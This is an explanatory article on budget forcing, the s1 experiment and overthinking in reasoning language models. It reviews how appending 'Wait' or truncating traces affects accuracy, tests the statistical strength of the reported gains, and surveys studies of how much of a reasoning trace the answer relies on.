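# What budget forcing and overthinking show about reasoning traces in language models

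## What is budget forcing, and what did the s1 experiment find?

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out its working at length before it answers a question. This working is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and it can run to thousands of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Budget forcing controls the length of the trace from outside the model. Software either cuts the trace off at a limit, or blocks the model's attempt to finish and usually adds the word "Wait", after which the model continues writing. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced the technique in *s1*, along with their own model, s1-32B. The paper drew attention for showing that a model made to continue in this way sometimes corrected a wrong answer.

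The work was a response to o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI announced in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose with more training and also with more time spent on each question. Raising accuracy by spending more computation when the model answers, without changing its training, is called test-time scaling. The extra computation can go into one longer trace (sequential scaling) or into several independent traces followed by a vote on their answers (parallel scaling). On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), for example, parallel scaling raised the score of o1-preview, an early version of o1, from 44.6% with one trace per problem to 56.7% with the consensus answer from 64 traces. OpenAI kept the raw traces hidden and did not publish its method. Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest method that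 would give both strong reasoning and test-time scaling.

### Three claims about extra tokens

Talk of models that "think longer" tends to run three claims together, and the s1 experiment bears on them very unequally.

The claim that extra tokens raise accuracy is the easiest to check, because it only requires running the same model with and without a reasoning trace. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that its Qwen-4B model scored 77.1% with the trace on, using an average of 8,728 tokens, and 53.0% with it off, using an average of 1,943. This shows that the model does better with a trace, but not whether the last thousand tokens of a long trace improve its accuracy.

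Another claim is that the answer depends on the computation done in those tokens. A language model works in passes. Each pass reads everything so far, does a limited amount of work and yields one token. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)),

where S(k) is the text after k passes, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". Nothing else carries over from one pass to the next, so a result that the model will need later has to sit in the text or be worked out again. A trace can therefore help in two ways: through what it records, or simply because more tokens mean more passes. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to tell these apart by pairing a shorter and a longer trace that the same model had written for the same question on the same plan. For 13 reasoning models the longer trace was no more accurate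 (a difference of minus half a percentage point on a set of competition problems). Where length did help, in other models, the surplus text tended to contain checking. It is also possible for a trace to be largely idle, if the model would have given the same answer without it. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) sets out a direct test: compare the model's immediate answer with its answer after its own trace, after a correct trace supplied from outside, after a slightly corrupted one, and after irrelevant text of equal length. Computation that happens during the trace and that the final answer needs is what "deliberation" would have to mean here, if the word is to mean anything testable.

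The last claim is that the text truthfully describes the computation. Levy and colleagues use an analogy to explain why this does not follow from the other two. You are solving a problem on a whiteboard, but your memory resets every ten seconds, and you can add only one word between resets. You would write down whatever you needed after the next reset. You might do several steps in your head and note only the result, or use a private shorthand. You would need the board to solve the problem, but it would give anyone else a poor account of how you solved it.

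The s1 experiment measured accuracy, so it speaks to the first of these claims. What it can say about the other two is indirect.

### Making s1-32B

Muennighoff and colleagues cut a pool of about 59,000 questions, mostly mathematics and science, to 1,000. They removed badly formatted items, then dropped as too easy every question that either of two existing Qwen models could answer. To keep the set varied, they sorted the remaining questions by subject and picked subjects at random. Within each subject they favoured questions with longer traces, using length as a sign of difficulty. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, and Wang and Reid find that a model's longer traces come disproportionately from its harder attempts. But it also means that the model learned from examples chosen partly for their length.

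The traces came from Google's Gemini Thinking Experimental. The team fine-tuned (further trained) an existing model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to predict the Gemini text token by token. Training one model to imitate another's output in this way is called distillation, and it produced s1-32B. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples gave no substantial gain over training on the chosen thousand.

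When the team graded the Gemini solutions in the final set, only 53.6% were correct. Yang (2026), a co-author of the s1 paper, concludes from this in *Continually Self-Improving AI* that fine-tuning of this sort teaches "reasoning patterns rather than correct answers", and that the ability to reason was already latent in the Qwen model from its original training. This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, because about half the examples were still right and a wrong solution to a hard problem can contain a good deal of sound algebra. It seems safe to say that s1-32B learned a manner of writing, including the habit of going back over its work, which budget forcing relies on.

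### Both halves of budget forcing

A reasoning model ends its trace with a special end-of-thinking token and then writes its answer. Budget forcing controls when that token appears.

To impose an upper limit, the software counts tokens as the model writes. If the model is still thinking when the count reaches the limit, the software inserts the end-of-thinking marker itself, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". Because the trace now looks finished, the model gives its best answer so far.

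To impose a minimum, the software suppresses the marker when the model is about to produce it and optionally writes "Wait" in its place. If it adds "Wait", the model continues from the question, its own trace and that word, and nothing in the text marks the word as inserted. In traces of this style, "Wait" often comes just before a second look, so the model is likely to continue by rechecking its work. The software can repeat this each time the model is about to produce the marker.

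In the paper's example, the model counts the r's in "raspberry", gets 2 and is about to end its trace. The software blocks the ending and adds "Wait". The model then recounts, correctly gets 3, and attributes its earlier answer to reading the word quickly. That explanation is doubtful, because a model that takes in a word as one or two tokens does not read it quickly or slowly in any ordinary sense. The example therefore supports the accuracy claim but not the truthful-description claim.

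Muennighoff and colleagues also tried less direct ways of controlling trace length. Telling the model in its prompt how many tokens to use worked badly because it could not keep count. When they instead resampled until a trace fit the limit, accuracy fell as the limit rose. Budget forcing always meets its length target because it does not depend on the model following an instruction.

### What happened to the scores

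The team tested s1-32B on AIME24, the 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination; MATH500, 500 competition math problems; and GPQA Diamond, 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Accuracy rose with the token budget. Much of that rise comes from loosening the upper limit, which is unsurprising because a tight limit cuts the model off before it has finished. The more interesting part of the curve is past the point where the model would have stopped by itself.

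On AIME24, accuracy rose from 50.0% with no forced continuation to 56.7%, and levelled off by the time the software had blocked the ending six times. Blocking it too often tended to send the model into repetitive loops. The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in, also limits how far the method can go. Yang suggests rotating through different strings or penalising repetition to extend it further. The paper also reports that this sequential approach beat majority voting with the original Qwen model. Later attempts to apply the method to other models have gone less well. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), for example, reported that accuracy fell with each added round of forcing.

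The lead over o1-preview of up to 27% on competition mathematics, reported in the abstract, is a relative figure. s1-32B scored 56.7% and o1-preview scored 44.6%, a gap of 12.1 percentage points, which is 27% of 44.6. Most of s1-32B's improvement over the original Qwen model came from fine-tuning. The Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 problems, while s1-32B solved 15 without budget forcing and 17 with it. The comparison with o1-preview is also slightly uneven, because 44.6% is not a whole number of problems out of 30 and so must be an average over several runs, while 17 out of 30 is from a single run.

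Does it have to be "Wait"? The team compared several strings, blocking the ending twice in each case:

| Forced continuation | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Twice, no string added | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Twice, "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Twice, "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Twice, "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

"Wait" performs best, and the authors recommend it, but it beats "Hmm" by only one AIME problem across all 728 questions. On GPQA Diamond, "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively" each lead to four more correct answers out of 198. On MATH500, neither "Wait" nor "Hmm" changes the score.

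### How large the effect is

AIME24 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The headline gain from 50.0% to 56.7% is two more problems solved, and the gain in the table from appending "Wait" twice is one more.

A sign test shows that a net gain of two problems is weak evidence that forcing helps. The test counts only the problems whose result changed. If "Wait" had no systematic effect, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. In the case most favourable to the method, two problems would have been gained and none lost. The probability that two changes would both be gains or both be losses by chance is 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5. If three problems were gained and one lost, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be 0.625. With no losses, it would take six gains, a rise of 20 points, to get below the customary threshold of 0.05.

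The evidence from GPQA is somewhat stronger, but four gains and no losses give a p of 0.125, which is still above the threshold. The only difference in the table that is hard to attribute to chance is a drop on MATH500, where continuing with no string solved 14 fewer problems. Even if that net loss came from 24 problems lost and 10 gained, p would be about 0.02. So there is decent evidence that blocking the ending and adding nothing hurts performance, and much weaker evidence that adding "Wait" improves it.

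The AIME24 curve climbs over successive rounds of forcing, but this adds little evidence beyond its end points because the rounds are not independent trials. They all use the same 30 problems, and a trace with four "Wait"s continues the trace with two.

Scores could also shift noticeably between runs with identical settings, as Muennighoff and colleagues note in an appendix. They ran the model at temperature zero, meaning that it always takes the most probable next token, which should give the same output every time. *Projected Distillation* (2026) describes the same problem and traces it to the way the server groups requests together, which alters the arithmetic slightly and can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. In a trace thousands of tokens long, one changed token can lead to a different answer.

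When the model samples its tokens at random, as is more usual, scores vary widely between runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points from the random seed alone, with the largest on small sets like AIME24. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) shows one model's scores ranging from 30% to 70% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. These figures do not transfer directly to a model at temperature zero, but a gain of 6.7 points is well within the variation other researchers have seen when rerunning the same model.

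The s1 test was too small to show whether "Wait" helps. Its results could easily have come from a true improvement of five or six points, or from no improvement at all.

The s1 paper says, fairly modestly, that forcing a continuation can lead the model to double-check its answer, often fixing incorrect reasoning steps. The raspberry trace shows that this can happen. It is harder to conclude from a net gain of two problems that it happens often, although a model may fix a step without changing its final answer, which accuracy would not measure. The researchers preferred one long trace to many short ones because later computation can build on earlier results, but they did not test this by checking which parts of a trace the answer relied on. They also did not claim that a longer trace means more deliberation, or that what s1-32B writes after "Wait" is a true report of how it reached its new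 answer.

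## Does adding "Wait" reliably make a model more accurate?

Adding "Wait" does not reliably make a model more accurate. In tests larger than the s1 experiment, it has raised some models' accuracy by several points, mostly on problems where the model would otherwise have stopped early. It usually does little on hard competition problems, and repeating it many times stops helping or lowers accuracy. Most of the rise in accuracy shown in the s1 paper's curve has a cause other than "Wait".

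### A curve that comes from cutting traces short

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) examined each part of the s1 method on AIME24: fine-tuning on long traces, cutting traces off at a limit, and adding "Wait". Lowering the limit produced the familiar curve, in which accuracy rises with trace length, in all four models that could be made to stop at the limit. Two of them, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had never been trained on long traces.

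The reason is almost mechanical. Suppose that a model can solve problem i if it gets ℓᵢ tokens to work with. Leaving lucky guesses aside, its accuracy under a limit of L tokens is

A(L) = (number of solvable problems with ℓᵢ ≤ L) / (number of problems).

Accuracy measured this way never falls as the token limit L rises, and it can never exceed the model's accuracy with no limit. Wu found that the two Qwen models began to lose correct answers once the limit was about 100 tokens below their usual length, while s1-32B could still solve some problems with a third of its output. The curves rise for both kinds of model, but they don't show either kind doing better than it does without intervention.

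### What models do after "Wait"

Wu saw little progress when s1-32B continued past its natural stopping point. Its accuracy stayed roughly level for the first few rounds of "Wait", then fluctuated as its answer to a single problem switched between right and wrong. Even while accuracy was level, the model did not always solve the same problems. Of two problems, it solved only the first after one "Wait" and only the second after two.

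Wu then ran four other models three times each on the 30 problems, dropping one run of DeepSeek-V3 because its output was nonsense. All figures are percentages:

| Measure | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | r1-distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at first | 28.3 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 77.8 |
| Accuracy after one "Wait" | 30.0 | 14.4 | 16.7 | 77.8 |
| Accuracy after two | 30.0 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 77.8 |
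| Same answer after first "Wait" | 85.0 | 85.6 | 70.0 | 98.9 |
| Same answer after second | 98.3 | 87.8 | 82.0 | 97.8 |
| Same response, word for word, after second | 86.7 | 12.0 | 1.1 | 55.6 |

The accuracy gains were one, two, three and zero extra correct answers, or six in 330 attempts. The repetition figures are more informative. DeepSeek-V3 often wrote that it would re-check its answer, then repeated its previous response exactly. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, reduced the repetition but lowered accuracy in most of the models. However, Wu sent these models their finished responses back with "Wait" attached, which is closer to asking for a second opinion than to preventing a trace from ending.

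Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, went much further, forcing 40 continuations on each of 90 AIME problems. They tested QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, and LIMO, which like s1-32B was fine-tuned on a small set of traces. They also tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, an openly released rival to o1, with 1.5, 14 and 32 billion parameters (1.5B, 14B and 32B). QwQ and the 1.5B model got steadily worse. LIMO and the 14B and 32B models improved at first and then fluctuated, with no further benefit after about ten rounds. The rate at which models corrected wrong answers stayed below 10% throughout. When the 14B and 32B models started with a wrong answer, they kept it at least 70% of the time. QwQ kept its wrong answers only 32% of the time, but it mostly replaced them with other wrong answers.

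A little arithmetic shows why the same word can help one model and hurt another. Let a be the accuracy before a round of "Wait", c the chance that the round corrects a wrong answer, and b the chance that it spoils a right one. The new accuracy is

a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c,

which is an improvement only if c/b is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that is already right 80% of the time must fix wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones. If b and c stayed constant, accuracy would drift towards c/(b + c) and settle there, much as it did in the larger models. Constant rates would not normally give a rise followed by a fall. For that, the rates themselves have to get worse as the trace grows.

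### Gains on easier problems, then a fall

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy rose and then fell as traces got longer in three models of 1.5B to 8B parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average trace grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. Like the s1 plot, the paper's plot mixes truncated traces with traces extended by "Wait". But the model's traces averaged 385 tokens without intervention, so the whole rise and fall comes from forced continuation. The rise amounts to about 67 more correct answers out of 1,320, which is hard to attribute to chance.

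Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) tested the same three models in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, using repeated samples, including 64 per AIME question. The figures below are for up to three forced continuations and a cap of 9,216 tokens. The last column is for a token they trained to make a model continue thinking.

| Model and test | No forcing | "Critique your previous step and try again" | "Alternatively" | "Hmm" | "Wait" | Trained token |
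|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.1 | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 94.9 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 78.4 | 77.8 | 79.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 93.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B, AIME24 | 23.9 | 23.1 | 23.5 | 24.5 | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Qwen 7B, AIME24 | 46.1 | 46.4 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 46.8 |
| Llama 8B, AIME24 | 35.7 | 35.7 | 36.9 | 38.2 | 38.4 | 41.3 |

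The standard errors are at most 0.7 points on GSM8K and 0.9 points on AIME24. Adding "Wait" therefore gives a clear gain on GSM8K for all three models, but on AIME24 only for the Llama model.

Adding "Wait" probably helps more on the easier test because these models stop early there. The 1.5B model in the experiments by Ghosal and colleagues averaged 385 tokens on GSM8K and 2,657 on MATH-500, so more errors remain for a second look to catch on GSM8K. AIME traces are already long, and some may reach the token limit before "Wait" can have any effect. Zeng and colleagues similarly found that most of the improvement in their larger models came from revising short solutions.

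The measured effect also depends on how answers are graded. When a script accepted only correctly formatted answers, adding "Wait" lowered the 1.5B model's GSM8K score from 66.0% to 62.9%. When Ringel and colleagues had another model judge the answers that the script could not read, adding "Wait" raised the score from 78.1% to 80.1%.

The late fall in accuracy may be partly avoidable. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary budget forcing with their own method, Min-Seek, over up to 100 forced thoughts and beyond. Min-Seek changes how the software stores earlier text and numbers its positions before each new thought, and it kept accuracy stable over a much wider range. This suggests that some of the fall comes from handling very long text rather than from reconsidering the answer.

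### Is the early gain an illusion?

Ghosal and colleagues think that adding "Wait" raises accuracy largely by making the model's answers more varied, not by improving its reasoning. A wider spread of answers includes the correct one more often, up to a point.

They illustrate this with a model in which answers lie along a line. The model's answers form a bell curve with variance σ_π². The reward is another bell curve, centred on the correct answer, with variance σ_r². Let d be the distance between the two centres. The expected reward is the integral of the product of the two curves. That integral equals the probability density, at zero, of the difference between one independent draw from each curve. The difference has mean d (up to sign) and variance S = σ_π² + σ_r², so

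E[reward] = (2πS)^(−1/2) · exp(−d²/2S).

The derivative of the logarithm of the expected reward with respect to S is (d² − S)/(2S²). It is positive when S is below d² and negative when S is above d², so the expected reward is highest at S = d².

Suppose the average answer stays fixed, the centres are 3 apart and the reward variance is 1. With an answer variance of 0, the model gives the same wrong answer every time and the expected reward is about 0.004. With a variance of 8, the expected reward is 0.081, about 18 times as high. With a variance of 99, it falls to 0.038.

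To see whether real models behave this way, the team sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is higher when answers are more spread out. In the 1.5B model on GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as traces grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. It also rose in the 7B and 8B models.

This shows that the answers spread out, but not that the spread caused the gain. The curve would have the same shape if "Wait" first improved the typical answer and later degraded it, and entropy could rise in that case too. The analogy is also loose, because a maths benchmark gives no credit for near misses. Accuracy is the probability of the correct answer, so if that probability rises from 82% to 87%, the model is more accurate, whatever the reason.

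The formula makes the illusion account of the early rise less likely. Extra spread helps only when d² is larger than the reward variance, and it lowers the reward when the model is already on target. The 1.5B model answered 82% of GSM8K correctly without "Wait", so extra spread alone should have spoiled many right answers and only rarely corrected wrong ones. The variance account seems to fit the late fall better than the early rise. One way to test it would be to compare the most common answer to each question before and after adding "Wait". If only the spread has changed, that answer should usually stay the same.

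### Does the word matter?

One way to test whether "Wait" sets off useful checking is to ban it and see whether accuracy falls. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, making "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and a dozen or so similar words almost impossible for three large models to produce. The models had been trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts. Their traces on competition mathematics became 13% to 31% shorter, and their scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose or fell by about three points or less. The models still checked their work, but less often and in other words.

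Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned by distillation, did worse under the ban, losing more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. This is relevant to s1-32B, which also learned its style of reasoning by imitation. On easier problems, the words seem dispensable even for a distilled model. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) penalised them in the 1.5B R1 model, and responses on MATH500 shrank by about 1,000 tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. The paper also found that inserting a single "wait" into responses that had none made another "wait" about 100 times as probable over the next 20 tokens, which may be how repeated forcing ends in loops.

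Accuracy depends on which string is added. Ringel and colleagues found that "Hmm" works about as well as "Wait", while an explicit request to critique the previous step has no effect or slightly lowers accuracy. The effect therefore probably depends on what usually followed the word in the traces the model learned from, rather than on what the instruction means.

The team also trained a new token. They added it to the vocabulary, froze the rest of the model, and used reinforcement learning to adjust only the list of numbers that represents it. In the comparison they highlight, the trained token raised GSM8K accuracy by 4.2 points, compared with 1.3 points for a fixed word. Part of this apparent advantage came from tidier formatting, which the training had also rewarded. In one setting, the gain looked more than three times as large under the stricter script. Where "Wait" did not help, the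 trained token gave no significant benefit either.

In *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, a blog post for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul tried budget forcing on other model families, on models without reasoning training, and with keywords other than "Wait". They too report that it helps only in some cases.

### One long trace or several short ones

Even where adding "Wait" helps, using the same tokens another way might help more. The s1 comparison with majority voting does not settle this, because Muennighoff and colleagues ran the vote on the original Qwen model, which solved seven fewer AIME problems than s1-32B did without forcing. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of s1-32B's training with the effect of choosing forcing over voting.

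Ghosal and colleagues compared repeated "Wait"s with voting over independent traces, using the same model for both. With about 16,000 tokens per question on GSM8K, the 1.5B model's accuracy fell 11.8 points with repeated "Wait"s and rose 10.1 points with voting, a gap of about 22 points. This gap somewhat overstates voting's advantage, because accuracy with "Wait" had peaked much earlier. But voting still reached about 92%, against 87.3% for the best result with "Wait".

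Zeng and colleagues also found that voting helps on AIME. Going from two traces to 16 raised accuracy by 10 to 16 points in all five models, including QwQ, which "Wait" had made less accurate. The two-trace scores show roughly what one trace achieves, because a vote needs at least three traces to be useful. Sampling 16 traces takes considerable compute, though, and at small budgets a few forced revisions helped the 32B model when a second trace could not.

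However, *The Sequential Edge* found that sequential reasoning beat parallel reasoning in 95.6% of configurations when both used equal computation, across five open models and three benchmarks. Its sequential method ran several chains, each building explicitly on earlier attempts, rather than just adding "Wait". The case against budget forcing therefore does not apply to every method that builds on earlier reasoning.

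### Length that a model has learned to use

Wu argues that forcing is the wrong test of long traces, pointing to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. During training, its traces grew longer and its accuracy rose because longer work received more reward. A model trained this way has learned to use extra tokens, but a model that was about to stop when "Wait" was added may have nothing left to try.

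This is a fair reply, and many companies now offer learned length as a setting, often labelled low, medium or high effort. But here too, the gains shrink as effort increases. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) examined 151 pairings of models and benchmarks, using prices and token counts from spring 2026. Turning reasoning on helped a lot in competition mathematics and coding, and much less on tests that depend on recall. Raising the effort further added little. Moving GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model since superseded, from high to extra-high effort added 0.3 points on GPQA Diamond, which is less than one of the test's 198 questions. Judging from the paper's efficiency scores, that step took about 1.7 times as many tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard expert questions, the gain was 1.3 points. In some other cases, more effort lowered accuracy.

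The limit is clearest on factual questions. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on questions they had to answer from memory. On questions that required combining several facts, GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. The accuracy of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, hardly changed, although its traces became more than eight times as long. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but the smaller budget had often cut them off before they finished, which is the effect Wu found on AIME24.

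Zhao and colleagues explain the plateau by arguing that a longer trace can combine facts the model already holds but cannot supply an arbitrary fact that training never stored, such as an obscure person's birthday. A longer trace can also make the model more likely to guess. At higher effort, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave wrong answers to 25% more of the SimpleQA questions, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer.

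## How much of a long reasoning trace does the answer depend on?

Budget forcing lengthens a trace from outside the model. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, published a month before the s1 paper, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied how much of the text was useful in traces that models ended by themselves. They called the surplus text "overthinking", meaning that it wasted tokens, not that it reduced accuracy.

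Chen and colleagues' best-known example is the question "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?", which QwQ-32B-Preview answered in 901 tokens. They divided each response into "solutions", stretches of text that state an answer, and this response had 13. The first reached 5 after 39 tokens. Later ones reached it again by counting objects, subtracting, and converting the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

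Their measure, outcome efficiency, is the share of a response that the model writes up to its first correct answer, averaged over N questions:

ξ = (1/N) Σ σᵢ · (T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ)

Here Tᵢ is the length of response i in tokens, T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer, and σᵢ is 1 if the response contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For 2 plus 3, the efficiency is 39/901, or 4.3%. On MATH500, it averaged 52.3% for QwQ and 51.0% for DeepSeek-R1. Of the responses that contained a correct answer, over 92% had it in the first solution.

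The score reflects both how efficiently a model uses tokens and how often it is correct. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary model that writes one solution per question, gets 75.4%, which is its accuracy. The score also counts every token before the first correct answer as useful, even if the model could have reached the answer without it.

### Is a check that finds no error wasted?

Outcome efficiency relies on hindsight, so it does not show that about half of each trace involves no deliberation. Chen and colleagues noticed that the second solution often rechecks the first by the same method. This check counts as waste if the first answer was right, but as useful if the first answer was wrong and the check corrects it. The model has no answer key, so it cannot determine in advance whether a check will be useful.

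Suppose a model's first answer is right 92% of the time, and it then makes a single perfect check as long as the original solution. In 92% of responses the efficiency is 50%, and in the other 8% it is 100%. The average is

0.92 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.54.

This hypothetical model raises its accuracy from 92% to 100% with no pointless steps, and it scores 54%, about the same as QwQ and R1.

Real checks are much less reliable, and 12 checks of 2 plus 3 are hard to justify. Retraining provides better evidence of waste. Chen and colleagues trained QwQ on its own responses with the redundant solutions removed, and its output on MATH500 shrank by 48.6% with no loss of accuracy. The retrained model had no answer key either, so this result does not depend on hindsight. The result shows that a model can learn to do without much of the text, though the original model may still have used some of it.

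### Cutting the trace short

Forced answering is a more direct test. The experimenter cuts a trace off partway, as budget forcing does to impose an upper limit, and checks the answer. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, did this to 1,880 correct traces from four reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH-500. If a trace has N steps and k* is the smallest number of opening steps from which the model gives the right answer, its redundancy is

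ρ = 1 − k*/N.

Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across the eight pairings of model and test. In six of them, at least half the traces needed only the first step. Even on the hardest MATH-500 problems, redundancy was between 46% and 85%. Individual traces varied widely. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps on a question about the domain of log x² when one was enough, but it needed all 45 of its steps on a base-conversion problem.

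These figures measure how much of the trace the model can do without, but the part it keeps may not contain the answer. The forced answer was limited to 64 tokens, which left the model little room to finish the problem in writing, but it could still work out a short answer internally from the question. When Zhai and colleagues gave the same partial traces to a different model, GPT-4o mini, and told it to rely only on the reasoning shown, redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%. The difference was largest for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on MATH-500, where redundancy was 91% based on Qwen3's own answers and 31% based on GPT-4o mini's. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is good at reading its own style, but it may also just be better at the problems.

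They distinguish whether the model still needs a step to reach the answer from whether writing the step was useless. They measure only the first.

On MATH-500, deleting a single step from a complete trace changed the answer in only 80 of 8,507 cases. This is limited evidence that the deleted steps were unnecessary, because the end of a trace usually gives the answer away. For QwQ, the last 5% of the trace was enough to produce the answer every time. Deleting an earlier step leaves that ending in place, so the test cannot show whether the model could have written the ending without the step.

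### Why models keep going

Zhai and colleagues attribute the redundancy to training that rewards right answers and ignores length. In their mathematical model, a problem requires K successful steps, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and there is no penalty for using more tokens. They claim to prove that no strategy with a finite expected length is optimal.

The theorem is wrong as stated. A strategy that keeps trying until it has K successes will succeed with probability 1, with a finite expected length of K/p. The proof doesn't cover this strategy because it assumes that the number of attempts is independent of their outcomes.

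The claim does hold for a model that cannot detect whether it has finished. However many attempts such a model has made, it may still have fallen short, so another attempt always helps a little. With this restriction, the argument supports long traces and rechecking when token use doesn't matter and the model has no reliable sign that its answer is right.

### Right answers that models lose

Forcing a model to reason for longer can lower its accuracy, but models also replace right answers with wrong ones when nothing forces them to continue. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call this harmful overthinking, as opposed to verbose overthinking, which only wastes tokens. They forced an answer after every step and counted the questions on which a model was right at some point but wrong at the end. For Qwen3 and InternS1, two open reasoning models, the rate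 was 20% to 22% on GPQA and 33% on AIME 2025.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. Six models wrote 16 traces for each of 963 questions, and at each cut the team sampled 16 answers of up to 4,096 tokens each. For every trace, they found the earliest point at which accuracy was highest. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after that point, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9.0 percentage points lower than at that point.

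Across the 24 pairings of model and test, redundancy and loss were weakly negatively correlated. MATH500 had the most redundant text (78.8%) and the smallest loss (1.8 points), while GPQA had less redundant text (61.4%) and the largest loss (17.0 points).

Some of this loss is an artefact of choosing the best point afterwards. Suppose a model's true chance of being right is 50% throughout a trace. With 16 answers at each of 33 positions, roughly the number of positions in a trace of average length, the best position will score about 75% by luck. The trace will then appear to lose about 25 points even though the model's chance of being right never changed. If a model is nearly always right, luck can raise its best score only slightly, which may partly explain why the loss on MATH500 is so small.

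Caldarella and colleagues count any moment at which the model has the correct answer, and this has a similar weakness. A model that wavers among four options will pass through the right one fairly often. Their results partly address this problem. In their tests of models that reason about images, harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), even though it should be easier to guess correctly by chance on multiple-choice questions.

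Stopping at the first right answer would raise accuracy a great deal, but it requires knowing the right answer. Caldarella and colleagues also tried a practical rule, which stops the trace once the forced answer has stayed the same for five steps. In the image-reasoning models, this rule roughly halved trace length but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. So the text after the answer had apparently settled still added about two percentage points of accuracy.

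### Continuing or starting again

Being able to answer from part of a trace does not show what that part is worth, since the model might do equally well by spending the same tokens on a fresh attempt. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, made this comparison with two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 problems from MATH, or 178 pairs of model and problem. If the cut comes after t tokens and the model gets B more, the advantage of continuing is

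adv(t) = p(t; B) − R(t + B),

where p is the success rate from the partial trace and R is the success rate of fresh attempts with the same total number of tokens.

For 13 of Ministral's problems, continuing from the last and longest partial trace tested led to the right answer at least 75% of the time. Nine of these problems allowed an exact comparison with fresh attempts at equal budgets, and continuing did better on all nine, by a median of 31 points. Bulut selected the cases by how well the continuation had done, which biases the sample in favour of continuing. Yet fresh attempts with the largest budget tested, 8,192 tokens, reached the same 75% threshold on 11 of the 13 problems. The partial traces mostly saved computation and seldom led to an answer that the model could not reach without them.

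Only one of the 178 pairs met Bulut's test for needing its own partial trace. That proportion makes such cases look rarer than they are, because in 84 pairs the model did not solve the problem reliably at all, and in 43 it could do so from the first 16 tokens or fewer. A partial trace had a real chance to matter only in the remaining 51 pairs, which include the one that met the test.

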